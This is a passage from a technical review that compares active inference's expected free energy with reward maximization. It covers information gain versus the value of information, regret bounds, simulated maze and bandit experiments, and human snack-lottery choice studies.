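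Their wider reading is coherent, but the mathematics doesn't favour it over the opposite reading. In an MDP, minimizing the recursive form of G maximizes the expected total of r(s, a), so a reinforcement learning researcher could just as well call it a special case of reward maximization, with a reward that includes a bonus for unpredictable transitions. To decide which aim is more general, we would need a reason to count that bonus as part of the agent's goal or as a departure from it.

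## Is its information gain term the same as the value of information?

It would be easier to say whether the information bonus in G belongs to an agent's goal if the bonus measured what information is worth to the agent. Proponents have claimed that it does. In *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston and colleagues equate the information gain term, which they call intrinsic value, with the value of information in economics, and cite a 1966 paper by the decision analyst Ronald Howard. But Howard's quantity is measured in units of reward, and it depends on what the agent can do with the information. (The numerical examples here are original arithmetic from the published formulas.)

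### What an observation is worth

Howard asked how much reward a decision maker would give up to have an uncertainty resolved, for instance by a clairvoyant. Wei restates the idea for ordinary, imperfect observations, following an extension by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. An agent with belief b that must choose now picks the action with the highest expected reward:

value without observing = max over a of Σ b(s) R(s, a)

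If it can choose after the observation o, it can pick a different action for each observation:

value with observing = Σ P(o) [ max over a of Σ b(s | o) R(s, a) ]

The value of information is the expected utility of choosing the best action after seeing an observation, minus the expected utility of choosing the best action without seeing it. It is never negative, because the agent could ignore the observation and do what it would have done without it. It is zero if the same action remains best whatever the agent observes.

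Suppose a reward of 1 is in the left or the right arm of a maze, with probability 0.5 each. An agent that guesses can expect 0.5, and an agent that first sees a reliable cue gets 1. The cue is therefore worth 0.5. Its information gain is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If the reward were 100, the cue would be worth 50, but the information gain would still be 0.693.

Some variations show how loosely information gain and the value of information are connected. In one, the cue is right only 80 per cent of the time. In another, the agent also knows beforehand that the reward is on the left with probability 0.9. An 80 per cent cue pointing right then raises the probability of "right" only to 0.31, so the agent should go left anyway. In the last row, a driver gains 1 by overtaking and loses 1,000 in a collision, and there is a car in the next lane 1 per cent of the time. Without checking the mirror, the driver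 should stay put and get 0, but checking it lets the driver overtake safely 99 per cent of the time.

| Observation | Value of information | Information gain (nats) | Value per nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable cue | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.72 |
| 80 per cent cue | 0.30 | 0.193 | 1.56 |
| 80 per cent cue, reward probably on the left | 0 | 0.073 | 0 |
| Driver's mirror | 0.99 | 0.056 | 17.7 |

In G, every nat of information is worth 1/β units of reward. β would have to be 1.39 to value the reliable cue correctly, but 0.057 for the mirror. No finite β gives the correct value for the third row.

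### Paying to see an irrelevant cue

If the cue instead shows the result of a coin toss unrelated to the arms, its value of information is zero, because seeing the result makes no action better or worse. The information gain is still 0.693 nats if the agent's model includes the coin as a hidden state.

Suppose the agent can either look at the coin or collect a sure reward of r. It has no preference about what the cue shows, and its preferences over rewards are given by P̃ ∝ exp(βR). Apart from a constant, −G is βr for taking the reward and 0.693 for looking at the coin, so the agent gives up any reward below 0.693/β to see the coin. At β = 1, this threshold is higher than the reliable cue's value to a reward maximizer.

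The limit is higher for larger irrelevant facts. For a random number with 100 digits, it is 230/β.

A modeller can avoid this by leaving the coin out of the hidden states, but that means deciding which facts matter without help from the formula for G.

### Gershman's two versions

Gershman examines when minimizing G amounts to seeking information and nothing else. He starts with a version in which the agent's own prediction takes the place of the preference distribution. With an exact posterior, this gives

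G = −information gain + H[ Q(o | plan) ]

He concludes that minimizing G is equivalent to maximizing information gain if the plan also determines the observations, because their entropy is then zero. This is correct but trivial, because the information gain is then also zero for every plan. An agent can't learn anything from an observation it can already predict with certainty.

More generally, when the predictions serve as the preferences, the risk is zero, so the entropy and information gain terms in G add up to the ambiguity. Gershman interprets the entropy term as an aversion to variable outcomes, but the information gain term cancels the variability that comes from the hidden states, leaving only an aversion to noise. G reduces to information gain in a useful way only when preferences are flat, as in optimal Bayesian design.

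In Gershman's second version, the preferences are separate from the predictions, and G rewards both information gain and preferred outcomes. He argues that information seeking isn't a distinctive prediction, because an ordinary utility maximizer also seeks information when it has several decisions to make. The reliable cue supports his argument, since both kinds of agent may give something up to see it. The coin is an exception because its information is irrelevant, as the barometers' was when nothing was at stake. An experiment with irrelevant information could therefore distinguish the two objectives.

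### Four planners

Wei compares an agent that minimizes G with the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximizes expected reward while accounting for everything the agent may observe later. He describes both as belief MDPs, in which the agent's belief takes the place of the state. A belief MDP needs a reward for each belief and action, and a rule for how beliefs change.

For G, the reward is the expected log preference plus the information gain. The rule is open-loop:

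b′(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

This carries the old belief forward through the dynamics without using any observation. In the maze, an agent that plans this way assigns the cue 0.693 nats of information gain but assumes it will still consider both arms equally likely afterwards. The Bayes-optimal policy is computed with no information gain in the reward and with beliefs updated by Bayes' rule after each possible observation.

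The reward and the belief rule can be combined in four ways, which gives four planners. Suppose the agent first either looks at a cue or collects a sure reward, then chooses an arm. For simplicity, we score the final choice by its expected reward alone. The table gives the largest sure reward that each planner would give up to look at the cue.

| Planner | Reliable cue | Irrelevant coin |
|---|---|---|
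| Open-loop, reward only | 0 | 0 |
| Open-loop, with information gain (standard G) | 0.693/β | 0.693/β |
| Closed-loop, reward only (Bayes-optimal) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Closed-loop, with information gain (sophisticated inference) | 0.5 + 0.693/β | 0.693/β |

The open-loop reward maximizer never gives up reward to see the cue, because its plan makes no use of it. Adding information gain rewards it for looking, and it can then replan and choose the correct arm. Wei's main idea is that this bonus makes up for the planner's failure to account for what it will learn. At β = 1.39, the standard agent gives up exactly as much reward for the cue as the cue is worth, but it would give up the same amount for the coin.

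Wei adds in an appendix that defining the predictions differently leads to the opposite mistake. If the agent predicts whole state trajectories and chooses each later action as if it will know the state by then, the objective becomes an approximation called QMDP. In the maze, this agent expects to find the reward whether or not it looks at the cue, so it has no reason to look.

Wei also proves an inequality that connects information gain to the value of information. For a single decision, it is

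value of information ≤ R_max × √(2 × information gain)

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. For the reliable cue, the right-hand side is 1.18, and the true value is 0.5. For the coin, the right-hand side is also 1.18, but the true value is 0. An observation with no information gain is therefore worthless, but a large information gain guarantees nothing.

### Does the bonus reduce regret?

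Regret is the expected reward an agent loses by not following the best policy. Wei's main theorem gives an upper bound on the regret of the two open-loop planners when they act in the same environment and can update their beliefs as they go:

regret without bonus ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + (C + 1) γ R_max I / (1 − γ)²

regret with bonus ≤ the same bound − (C + 1) I / (1 − γ)

The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps the agent plans ahead. I is the average information gain per step under the Bayes-optimal policy, and ε measures how much the planner's choices differ from that policy's. C is an upper bound on how much more often the planner reaches any combination of belief and action than the Bayes-optimal policy does.

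The bonus lowers the bound by an amount proportional to the planning horizon, while the main term grows with the square of the horizon. The bonus removes a fraction (1 − γ)/(γ R_max) of the main term. With γ = 0.9, this is 11 per cent when R_max = 1 and 1.1 per cent when R_max = 10.

The theorem assumes, among other things, that the information gain is at least 2 nats for every belief and action that the policies encounter. Wei needs this because the proof replaces √(2x) with x, and √(2x) is no larger than x only when x is at least 2. He calls the assumption conservative and says he made it partly for numerical reasons.

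This assumption is severely restrictive. Information gain can't exceed the entropy of the agent's belief, which is at most ln N for N hidden states. Since ln 7 is 1.95, a problem needs at least eight hidden states to satisfy the assumption even once. If the hidden state never changes, the total information gain can't exceed ln N either, so ten such steps would require over 485 million states. Wei's theorem has an infinite horizon, so the hidden state must keep changing in ways the agent can't predict.

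Another assumption, meant to keep the agent from being distracted, is that an observation on average raises the reward the agent can expect by more than it lowers the information still to be gained. But Wei takes this average over what the Bayes-optimal policy does. That policy gives up no reward to look at the irrelevant coin, so the assumption can hold even if the agent minimizing G would give up reward to look. Wei also comes close to assuming the conclusion by assuming that ε is no larger with the bonus than without it, on the grounds that the bonus encourages the agent to seek information as the optimal policy does.

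Even where the assumptions hold, the bounds can be too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1, and C = 1 and I = 2, the smallest values the theorem allows, the bounds are at least 360 without the bonus and 320 with it. At this discount, rewards between −1 and 1 add up to between −10 and 10, so no policy's regret can exceed 20.

The role of C raises a more basic problem, which does not come from the literature. If C is finite, the planner never takes an action that the Bayes-optimal policy would not take in the same situation. If the sets of actions and observations are also finite, every action the planner takes is optimal and its regret is zero, with or without the bonus. If the planner does take an action that the optimal policy would not, C is infinite and so is the bound.

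A smaller upper bound on regret doesn't prove smaller regret. When the choice is between the irrelevant coin and a sure reward, the open-loop reward maximizer takes the reward and has no regret, while the agent with the bonus may give up the reward. Wei's argument shows how information gain can substitute for planning on future observations, but not that using information gain generally earns agents more reward.

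### Counting the same cue twice

Sophisticated inference doesn't need this substitute. It uses closed-loop planning, so its score for the reliable cue already includes the value of the better choice of arm that the cue makes possible. It adds the information gain to that value, which is why its limit in the table is 0.5 + 0.693/β.

In Friston and colleagues' gambling machine, the unsophisticated agent picks the revealing arm because it resolves uncertainty. The sophisticated agent also takes into account that its next choice will then be safe, which makes the revealing arm even more attractive. Wei concludes that sophisticated inference is no longer an approximation to the Bayes-optimal policy. Part of its objective matches that policy exactly, but the information gain makes the full objective depart from it.

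How much extra the agent gives up for information depends on what it would otherwise learn. Suppose we also count the information gained from the final choice of arm. An agent that skips the cue and guesses still learns where the reward was from whether it wins. It gains the same 0.693 nats one move later, so the bonuses cancel and an agent using sophisticated inference gives up exactly 0.5 for the cue. The bonus for the coin does not cancel, because choosing an arm reveals nothing about the coin.

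As Wei points out, a higher β shrinks the bonus relative to reward. At β = 10, the sophisticated agent gives up at most 0.07 for the coin, and as β goes to infinity it gives up nothing. But shrinking the bonus affects the two forms of active inference differently, because the bonus distorts how the sophisticated agent values information, while the standard agent seeks information only because of it. For the sophisticated agent, raising β always brings the amount it will give up for the reliable cue closer to the cue's true value, or leaves it there. The standard agent undervalues the cue once β exceeds 1.39, and as β goes to infinity it gives up nothing for it.

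In some models, the bonus has no effect on choice at any β. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries showed this for linear systems with normally distributed noise, where the agent's future uncertainty doesn't depend on its actions, so every plan has the same information gain. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) proves that this can change when the amount of noise depends on the state. Suppose a robot's uncertainty about its position has a variance of 1. If its sensor has a noise variance of 1 everywhere, a reading always provides 0.35 nats. If a lamp lowers the noise variance to 0.25 at one end of the room, a reading there provides 0.80 nats, and the robot has a reason to go there even if it doesn't need to know its position more precisely.

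### Can theory fix the weight?

The 2026 paper *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* addresses how much weight information gain should have, though not as a direct reply to Wei. For problems in which the agent makes any number of observations and then commits to a final action, it proves that minimizing the recursive form of G is the same as closed-loop planning with an information bonus of weight 1. The result also holds when the agent moves between observations, as long as neither moving nor observing changes the hidden facts. This agrees with Wei's description of sophisticated inference.

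The paper presents the weight of 1 on information gain as derived from the theory, and so needing no tuning, because reward and information are both in nats. But its agents use the task's rewards directly, without converting them to log preferences, and those rewards are not in nats. The effective weight therefore depends on the unit of reward. If we divide every reward by 100, as when converting pence to pounds, an agent with a weight of 1 behaves as an agent with a weight of 100 did before.

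In one of the paper's own tasks, the agent can inspect four arms at a cost of 0.5 each time before pulling one. The best arm pays 10 and the others pay 1. An agent that planned two steps ahead for reward alone earned 5.65 on average. Giving information gain a weight of 1 raised this to 6.27, and a weight of 100 lowered it to 3.78. The same "untuned" agent could therefore earn more or less than the reward planner, depending on the currency used for the rewards.

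The bonus can raise reward here even though the planning is closed-loop, because the agents look only a few steps ahead. With the 80 per cent cue and a 0.9 probability that the reward is on the left, one look is worthless because it cannot change the best choice. Two looks can change it if both point right, and together they are worth 0.028. An agent that can plan for only one look would therefore have no reason to start looking without an information bonus. Wei describes the same kind of compensation for a different limit on planning.

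The bonus can also lower the reward at the same planning depth. In a simulated inspection of eight components, giving the bonus a weight of 1 raised the share of correct diagnoses from 73.0 to 87.9 per cent but lowered the average reward from −17.85 to −20.60. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* calls this the best trade-off between reward and accuracy. But the rewards already included penalties of 50 for a missed fault and 5 for a false alarm, so the agent lost more reward in reaching these diagnoses than it gained from their accuracy.

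Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, treat the weight as adjustable. Their agent repeatedly queries an unknown function, both to learn about it and to find good values. It chooses each query to maximize information gain times a curiosity coefficient, minus expected regret. The coefficient corresponds to 1/β. They prove that the agent's beliefs converge on the truth and that its total regret stays below a bound if, among other conditions, the coefficient is large enough that at least one available query has a weighted information gain no smaller than its expected regret.

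If that query offers 0.05 nats of information at an expected regret of 0.1, the coefficient must be at least 2. It may have to rise as the agent learns and has less left to gain, so a fixed coefficient of 1 can't guarantee the result. But the bound on regret grows with the largest coefficient the agent uses, and Li and colleagues warn that excessive curiosity leads to needless exploration.

Their method has a further safeguard, because the designer specifies which unknown quantities count towards the information gain and can leave out an irrelevant coin.

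### Information as an end in itself

Proponents can concede that the information gain term is not Howard's value of information and still defend the bonus. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that G requires an agent to seek information beyond what its task needs, and regard this as an advantage because it accounts for curiosity. On this view, the agent values the cue for two separate ends, reward and knowledge, so sophisticated inference doesn't count it twice.

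*Active inference and artificial reasoning* also argues that reward-based methods can't produce such behaviour. Its reason is that uncertainty is a property of beliefs, so a value function defined only on states can't represent the benefit of reducing it. The paper claims that "one cannot learn to be curious", because what is worth finding out changes as the agent learns, so there is no fixed mapping from observations to actions for it to learn.

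The point about states is correct, but the Bayes-optimal policy is defined on beliefs, and it seeks useful information without a bonus for doing so. The claim about learning holds for a policy that depends only on the latest observation. A policy that takes the whole history of observations and actions as input can stay fixed while its behaviour changes, because the history determines the belief. Wei cites reinforcement learning work in which agents that learn such policies explore in a structured way.

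The demonstration in *Active inference and artificial reasoning* is a game in which the agent has to discover the rule that makes a response correct. It chooses the observations that best distinguish between the possible rules. Because the rule determines which responses succeed, learning it also has value in Howard's sense. A reward maximizer with the same set of possible rules and enough time to plan would have a reason to look for it too.

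The bonus has a better justification when an agent can't list the decisions it will face. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will later offer the agent a reward of 1 for naming how the coin landed. Seeing the coin is then worth 0.05, and an agent whose model omits this possibility would behave correctly with β = 13.9. Information gain can stand in for uses that the model omits, but only if β is set to suit them. It also doesn't distinguish facts that are likely to matter later from facts that aren't. Learning which of two equally likely locations has a building's fire exit provides exactly as many nats as seeing the coin.

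An agent may also simply want to know how the coin landed. Wei suggests that optimal behaviour in active inference might include gaining information and covering many possible states, as well as maximizing utility. Decision theory allows such a preference, since utility can depend on beliefs. But it is then a preference like any other, and the amount of reward an agent will give up for a nat of information varies between agents. For people, that amount has to be measured experimentally.

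## How do the two objectives compare in simulations and human choices?

A reward maximizer that plans on future observations already seeks useful information. If an experiment sets G against a reward maximizer that can't plan this way, G may win because of the rival's planning and not because of its objective. We therefore need to know what each rival could foresee, as well as how it scored. (The calculations of optimal behaviour, and those about individual participants, are original arithmetic from the published set-ups and tables.)

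### Three agents in a T-maze

Sajid and colleagues gave a simulated mouse two moves in a T-maze to find cheese in one of the upper arms. A cue in the lower arm indicated which one. The mouse's log preferences were 6 for the cheese, −6 for missing it and 0 for anything else, and the correct arm provided the cheese with probability 0.98. One agent minimized expected free energy (G), a second maximized expected utility, and a third maximized information gain.

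Over 50 trials, the agent that minimized G always went to the cue and then to the arm it indicated. The agent that maximized information gain also went to the cue, but then stayed there or returned to the centre. The utility maximizer started each trial by staying in the centre or visiting the cue, with equal probability. After visiting the cue, it went to the correct arm.

All three agents chose among the same ten fixed sequences of two moves. At the start of a trial, every sequence has an expected log preference of zero, apart from a shared constant, so the utility maximizer had no reason to prefer the cue. Going straight to an upper arm is equally good by this measure, so expected utility doesn't explain why the agent never did that. If the second move could depend on the cue, visiting the cue first would be worth 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 6 = 5.76. A closed-loop utility maximizer would therefore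 make the same moves as the agent that minimized G.

Sajid and colleagues also kept a score that didn't affect the agents' decisions. An agent got 5 points for reaching the cheese after visiting the cue, 10 for going there directly and −10 for choosing the wrong arm. The cheese was in the left arm on 46 of the 50 trials. Ignoring the 2 per cent of misses, an agent that always went left would score 420, and one that always followed the cue would score 250. None of the agents could exploit this pattern because the simulation included no learning between trials, so a reward learner that remembered earlier trials would have been a stronger competitor.

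### Epistemic priors and a corrected reward objective

Nuijten and colleagues compared three objectives that all take the form of variational free energy. Their own includes epistemic priors, the extra factors that turn variational free energy into an objective containing G. Another has only the agent's model and its preferences. The remaining objective adds an entropy correction that Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues proposed in 2024:

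F(corrected) = F(preferences only) + Σ ( H[ Q(state, next action) ] − H[ Q(state) ] )

The difference in brackets is the entropy of the agent's next action given its current state. Without this term, an agent can lower its free energy by making its own actions more random, and adding the term cancels that incentive. If the agent's beliefs follow its model and all actions are equally probable beforehand, the corrected objective reduces to negative expected log preference. It therefore serves as the reward-maximizing alternative.

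Their T-maze has five locations, and the agent can move only between neighbouring ones. It plans four steps ahead and replans after every move. The correct arm gives a reward of 1 and the wrong arm −1. Each method played 200 episodes:

| Method | Success | Cue visits | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Standard planning with G | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
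| Preferences only | 48% | 0% | −0.05 |
| Entropy-corrected reward | 52% | 0% | 0.05 |

The two agents without an information term went straight to an arm. Nuijten and colleagues explain that each kept choosing the same arm, so both succeeded about half the time.

An exact reward maximizer whose later actions could depend on its observations would also visit the cue, because doing so raises its expected reward from 0 to 1. The corrected objective doesn't produce this behaviour because, in the agent's beliefs, a later action can depend on where the agent is but not on what it has seen there. Since the cue is in the same place whichever arm it indicates, the agent can't represent the policy "go to the cue, then to the arm it shows".

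The agent with epistemic priors has the same limitation. It visits the cue because of the information bonus and takes the cue's message into account only when it replans. Wei describes this kind of compensation, in which a bonus substitutes for planning on future observations. Nuijten and colleagues conclude that the epistemic priors are necessary and sufficient for gathering information. Their T-maze supports sufficiency, but the priors are necessary only for planners that can't foresee how they will use an observation.

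### A maze in which the agent has to react

The Reactivity Maze is harder for agents that plan fixed sequences. It has five places arranged in a ring, one of which is the goal, and a knob with settings from 0 to 4. At setting 4, every move works. At lower settings, the agent may fall into a safe "sink" that it can't leave. The final reward is:

- 1 for being at the goal with the knob at 4
- −1 for being anywhere else on the ring with the knob at 4
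- 0.33 for being in the sink
- −0.33 for any other ending

A cue reveals which of two places is the goal, but an agent that leaves the cue lands at a random place on the ring. Its next move must therefore depend on both where it lands and what the cue showed. The agent's prior over actions also makes visiting the cue slightly less probable, a penalty of ln 1.2, or 0.18 nats.

Nuijten and colleagues ran 200 episodes for each method. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* later used 100, with a slightly smaller penalty for visiting the cue. The table gives success rates, with mean rewards in brackets.

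| Method | 200 episodes | Cue visits | 100 episodes | Cue visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic priors | 100% (1.00) | 100% | 98% (0.97) | 100% |
| Sophisticated inference | 94% (0.96) | 100% | 95% (0.93) | 100% |
| Standard planning with G | 61% (0.56) | 66% | 12% (0.07) | 55% |
| Entropy-corrected reward | 17% (0.18) | 0% | 44% (−0.12) | 0% |
| Preferences only | 0% (0.33) | 0% | 0% (0.33) | 0% |

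A reward maximizer with full closed-loop planning would visit the cue and then reach the goal, for a reward of 1. Without the cue, its best choice would be the sink, which gives 0.33, because guessing between the two possible goals has an expected reward of 0. In both experiments, the entropy-corrected agent earned less than the sink's reward, so it failed to maximize reward even among strategies that ignore the cue.

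Optimism may explain this in the experiment by Nuijten and colleagues. The correction removes the incentive for random actions, but the agent can still shift its belief about where the goal is. If its log preferences equal the rewards, the agent values a guess at ln(0.5e + 0.5/e), or about 0.43, which is more than the value of the sink.

The rival in the earlier experiment couldn't plan to use the cue. In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, the entropy-corrected agent instead planned as if it didn't need the cue, because its beliefs matched later actions to the goal's true location even without a visit to the cue. It gambled in every episode and reached the wrong place 56 per cent of the time.

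Standard planning with G drops from 61 to 12 per cent, which suggests that its performance depends heavily on the settings. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* also tests why fixed plans do badly. In one variant, the agent keeps its epistemic priors, but its later actions can't depend on future states or on the goal. This agent visits the cue in every episode but succeeds in only 1 per cent.

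The agent fails even though it can replan after leaving the cue, when it knows both the goal and its own position. The failure probably comes from what it does while still at the cue. From there, any fixed sequence of moves on the ring reaches the goal with probability 1/5, for an expected reward of −0.6. Turning the knob down looks safer, so the agent may do that before it finds out where it will land, but this makes its later moves unreliable.

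Both papers show that closed-loop planning matters in this maze. Neither includes a simulation of sophisticated inference without its information gain term, which would be needed to isolate the effect of the information bonus. That agent would still base its plans on what the cue might show, and the calculation above suggests that it would visit the cue for the reward alone.

### DoorKey

Nuijten and colleagues also used DoorKey, a standard test environment from reinforcement learning. The agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a six-by-six grid, but it sees only the nine squares around it. It plans 20 steps ahead, and each episode lasts at most 35 steps. They tested only the three variational objectives, with 100 episodes each, because the grid has too many states for the available implementations of sophisticated inference and standard planning with G.

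The agent with epistemic priors and the agent with the entropy-corrected reward each succeeded in 89 per cent of episodes, compared with 4 per cent for the agent with preferences only. Most of the improvement in this task therefore came from correcting how the agent plans. Nuijten and colleagues say that the epistemic priors neither helped nor hindered. But the priors may have slowed the agent down, since it needed 30.7 steps on average, compared with 27.3 for the agent with the entropy-corrected reward.

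Seeking reward is enough in DoorKey because the agent discovers the key and the door as it moves around, without having to visit a separate cue. The hidden facts still matter, so the task is a counterexample to the idea that an agent always needs an information bonus in a partly hidden world.

The reward planner in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* allowed a fairer comparison because it could use its observations to plan, though only a few steps ahead. Adding an information bonus to this planner had mixed effects on reward.

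### Bandit problems

Marković, Stojić and colleagues (2021) compared active inference with algorithms that reinforcement learning researchers had designed for exploration, in *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits*. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among several arms, each of which pays out with an unknown probability. In their main version, the best arm pays with probability 0.5 + ε and the others with probability 0.5. They used 10 to 80 arms and values of ε from 0.05 to 0.2, and averaged the results over 1,000 simulations.

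With some approximations, minimizing G becomes a simple rule, which is to choose the arm with the highest value of

β μ + 1/(2ν)

Here μ is the estimated probability of a payout and ν is the number of times the agent has tried the arm, plus two. β is 2λ in the paper's notation. The second term is an exploration bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the arm more.

One alternative was Bayesian UCB, which scores each arm by an optimistic estimate of its payout probability and becomes more optimistic over time. The other was optimistic Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each arm from the agent's beliefs, replaces any value below the arm's average with that average, and chooses the arm with the highest result. All the agents learned from their observations in the same way.

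When the payout probabilities never changed, the agent minimizing G did better than its rivals at first but worse in the long run. With ten arms, it was ahead for up to about 10,000 trials. After that, its total regret grew faster than theirs because some of the simulated agents minimizing G had settled on the wrong arm.

We can see from the rule how this happens. Marković and colleagues set β to 0.2 for these problems. Suppose the agent knows one arm well and correctly estimates its payout probability at 0.5. The best arm pays with probability 0.6, but the agent has had bad luck with it and estimates less than 0.45 after 48 tries. The estimates then differ by more than 0.05, which becomes more than 0.01 when multiplied by β. The bonus for the best arm is only 0.01, so the agent never tries it again. The probability of such bad luck is about 2 per cent. Bayesian UCB avoids such permanent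 mistakes because its estimate for a neglected arm keeps rising.

In another set of problems, the best arm changed at random, with a probability of 0.5 to 4 per cent on each trial. The agent minimizing G had lower regret than the other two agents in every condition where ε was fixed at 0.1, although the difference shrank as changes became more frequent or the number of arms grew. It usually had the lowest regret when the payout probabilities were redrawn at each change, too, but Bayesian UCB did better than the approximate rule when there were ten arms and changes were rare.

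The learning rule helps explain why a fixed bonus works better in these problems. When an outcome suggests that something has changed, the agent partly forgets what it had learned about every arm. This lowers ν, so the exploration bonus rises again and the agent returns to arms it had abandoned.

The comparison still favours G in one respect. Marković and colleagues chose β by inspecting the regret on these kinds of problems, and used 0.2 for fixed payouts and 1 for changing ones, whereas the rival algorithms had no corresponding parameter to tune. At β = 0.2, the agent's preferences assign a payout a probability of only 0.55. The comparison also left out algorithms that other researchers had tuned for switching bandits.

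Neither rival calculated the reward-maximizing policy either. Doing so requires planning ahead, because each choice affects what the agent will know next time. A Bayes-optimal agent would try an unfamiliar arm if the chance of making better choices later was worth the expected loss now. Marković and colleagues say that bandits require no planning ahead, but their reason is only that a choice doesn't affect which options or payouts come next. The study didn't measure how much better a Bayes-optimal agent would do than one using G.

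For fixed payouts, the best value of β fell as the number of trials grew, so more weight on information worked better in longer tasks. Marković and colleagues tried changing the weight over time and having the agent learn it, but neither prevented the long-run failure. Li and colleagues' condition can also require the weight to rise as the agent learns.

### Choosing between snack lotteries

An objective that earns less reward might still describe human choices better. In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) tested whether people prefer uncertain outcomes when expected utility is about the same.

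Twenty students in Salzburg, who had been asked not to eat for at least 3.5 hours, rated 18 snacks. The experiment used the six snacks in the middle of each student's ranking. On each of 300 trials, the student chose between two lotteries, each containing one to four different snacks with equal chances of being the prize. At the end, one trial was selected at random, and the student received a prize from the lottery they had chosen on it. In half the trials, the two lotteries had similar expected utilities but different numbers of snacks.

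In this task, the student makes no later decision that the outcome could improve, so even a perfect closed-loop reward maximizer gains nothing from the extra uncertainty. Outcomes are fully observed, so G is just risk. The two objectives differ only in the entropy of the outcome, which is ln n for a lottery with n snacks.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues first used a regression to predict choices from differences in expected utility, risk and entropy. Risk here has its usual economic sense, the variance of the utilities. Entropy had a positive effect on average. Its coefficient was positive for 16 of the 20 students, and statistically significant for 14 of those. Three other students significantly avoided entropy.

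They then compared the regression with and without entropy, using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. The comparison strongly favoured including entropy, but entropy can improve the score whether students seek it or avoid it. The regression with entropy scored better for 16 students, including the three who significantly avoided entropy.

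A more direct comparison fitted two complete models of choice to each student. One minimized risk in the active inference sense, and the other maximized expected utility. In both, the student's choices became more consistent as a "precision" parameter increased. On the scale Schwartenbeck and colleagues use, a higher BIC is better:

| Treatment of precision | Model with entropy | Expected utility |
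|---|---|---|
| Estimated for each student | −4,680 | −4,957 |
| The same for all students | −5,171 | −5,167 |

When each student has an individual precision, the model with entropy fits 15 of the 20 students better, though two of them by less than one point. One student accounts for 182 of the 276 points between the two models' totals. Schwartenbeck and colleagues used a group analysis that limits the influence of such outliers, and it still strongly favoured the model with entropy.

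### Could risk or noise explain the choices?

An ordinary risk-sensitive utility function can't easily explain a preference for lotteries with more possible snacks. The expected utility model freely estimates a separate utility for each snack, so it can already represent any attitude to risk that expected utility theory allows. It values a lottery at the average utility of its snacks, so a lottery can't be better than its best snack. The regression needed a separate variable for risk because it used the students' ratings, which may not be utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

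Random errors can't easily explain the preference either, because they would make choices between equally good lotteries more like coin tosses, without favouring the one with more snacks. Schwartenbeck and colleagues selected trials in which the entropy model gave one option at least a 70 per cent chance of being chosen and the expected utility model gave it at most 55 per cent. Students chose that option 75 per cent of the time, though two students had no such trials. This figure is not an independent test, because the models used to select the trials had been fitted to the same choices.

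The treatment of noise affects what we can conclude about active inference from the result. In the model with entropy, the log odds of choosing one lottery over another are the precision times the difference in risk. If two lotteries have the same expected log preference but one has twice as many snacks, the odds of choosing it are two to the power of the precision. Students should therefore choose four snacks over two 94 per cent of the time at a precision of 4, the value used for everyone in the restricted version, and 80 per cent of the time at a precision of 2.

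Using the same precision for every student therefore gives entropy the same influence on all of them, and the model then loses its advantage. The evidence supports a taste for entropy that varies in strength between people, not one that is equally strong in everyone. Even when precision was estimated for each student, seven estimates fell at the edge of the permitted range of 2 to 8, so the model may not have captured how much or how little those students cared about entropy.

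A more serious difficulty is that a lottery with more entropy always shows more snacks. A student who likes seeing several items, or who roughly adds up their appeal instead of averaging it, would make the same choices as one who prefers entropy. Schwartenbeck and colleagues say their theory might help to explain a perceptual preference for more items, but the experiment can't separate that preference from a preference for entropy.

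Their control experiment has the same problem. Nineteen people chose between sets of one to four colours, and the computer then displayed a random colour from the chosen set. Participants again tended to choose the larger sets. Schwartenbeck and colleagues argue that this choice lies outside economic theory because colours have no explicit utility. But expected utility theory doesn't require outcomes to be edible or useful, and someone can prefer one colour to another or prefer a varied display.

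Varying the odds while keeping the items the same would separate the two explanations. Both lotteries could contain the same four equally liked snacks. One would give each snack an equal chance, and the other would give one snack an 85 per cent chance and the rest 5 per cent each. Their entropies would be 1.39 and 0.59 nats, respectively. An agent minimizing G would choose the lottery with equal chances, while an expected utility maximizer would be indifferent.

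### Other models of human exploration

The snack experiment tested whether people like uncertain outcomes, but not whether they seek information in order to learn. In *Active inference and the two-step task*, Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022) reanalysed four public datasets from a task in which people make two decisions in a row and have to learn about uncertain rewards. They compared how well active inference and reinforcement learning described people's choices. Active inference did better on two datasets, in which people relied more on a model of the task and showed signs of directed exploration.

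This makes active inference a serious candidate for describing some people's behaviour in such tasks. However, a reward maximizer that plans to use what it learns can also show directed exploration. So although Gijsen and colleagues note that the standard reinforcement learning model sometimes describes behaviour inaccurately, this is not necessarily evidence against expected utility.

Flexible weights also make a good fit harder to interpret. *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* fits active inference and two kinds of reinforcement learning to people's choices. Its active inference model estimates a separate weight for each of the three terms of expected free energy (G) for every participant. These weights can show how much someone cares about reducing novelty, learning the hidden state or obtaining reward. But G fixes the weights relative to one another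 once the preferences are given. A good fit with free weights therefore supports a general mixture of reward and curiosity, of which G is one case. The same formula describes a person who cares only about reward when both information weights are zero.

Sumiya and Katahira (2020), in *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning*, propose a model in which surprise lowers the value of whatever outcome a person receives. They measure surprise by the size of the prediction error, the difference between the predicted and actual outcomes, whether the outcome is better or worse than predicted. The model predicts that people will become more risk averse when an option often surprises them.

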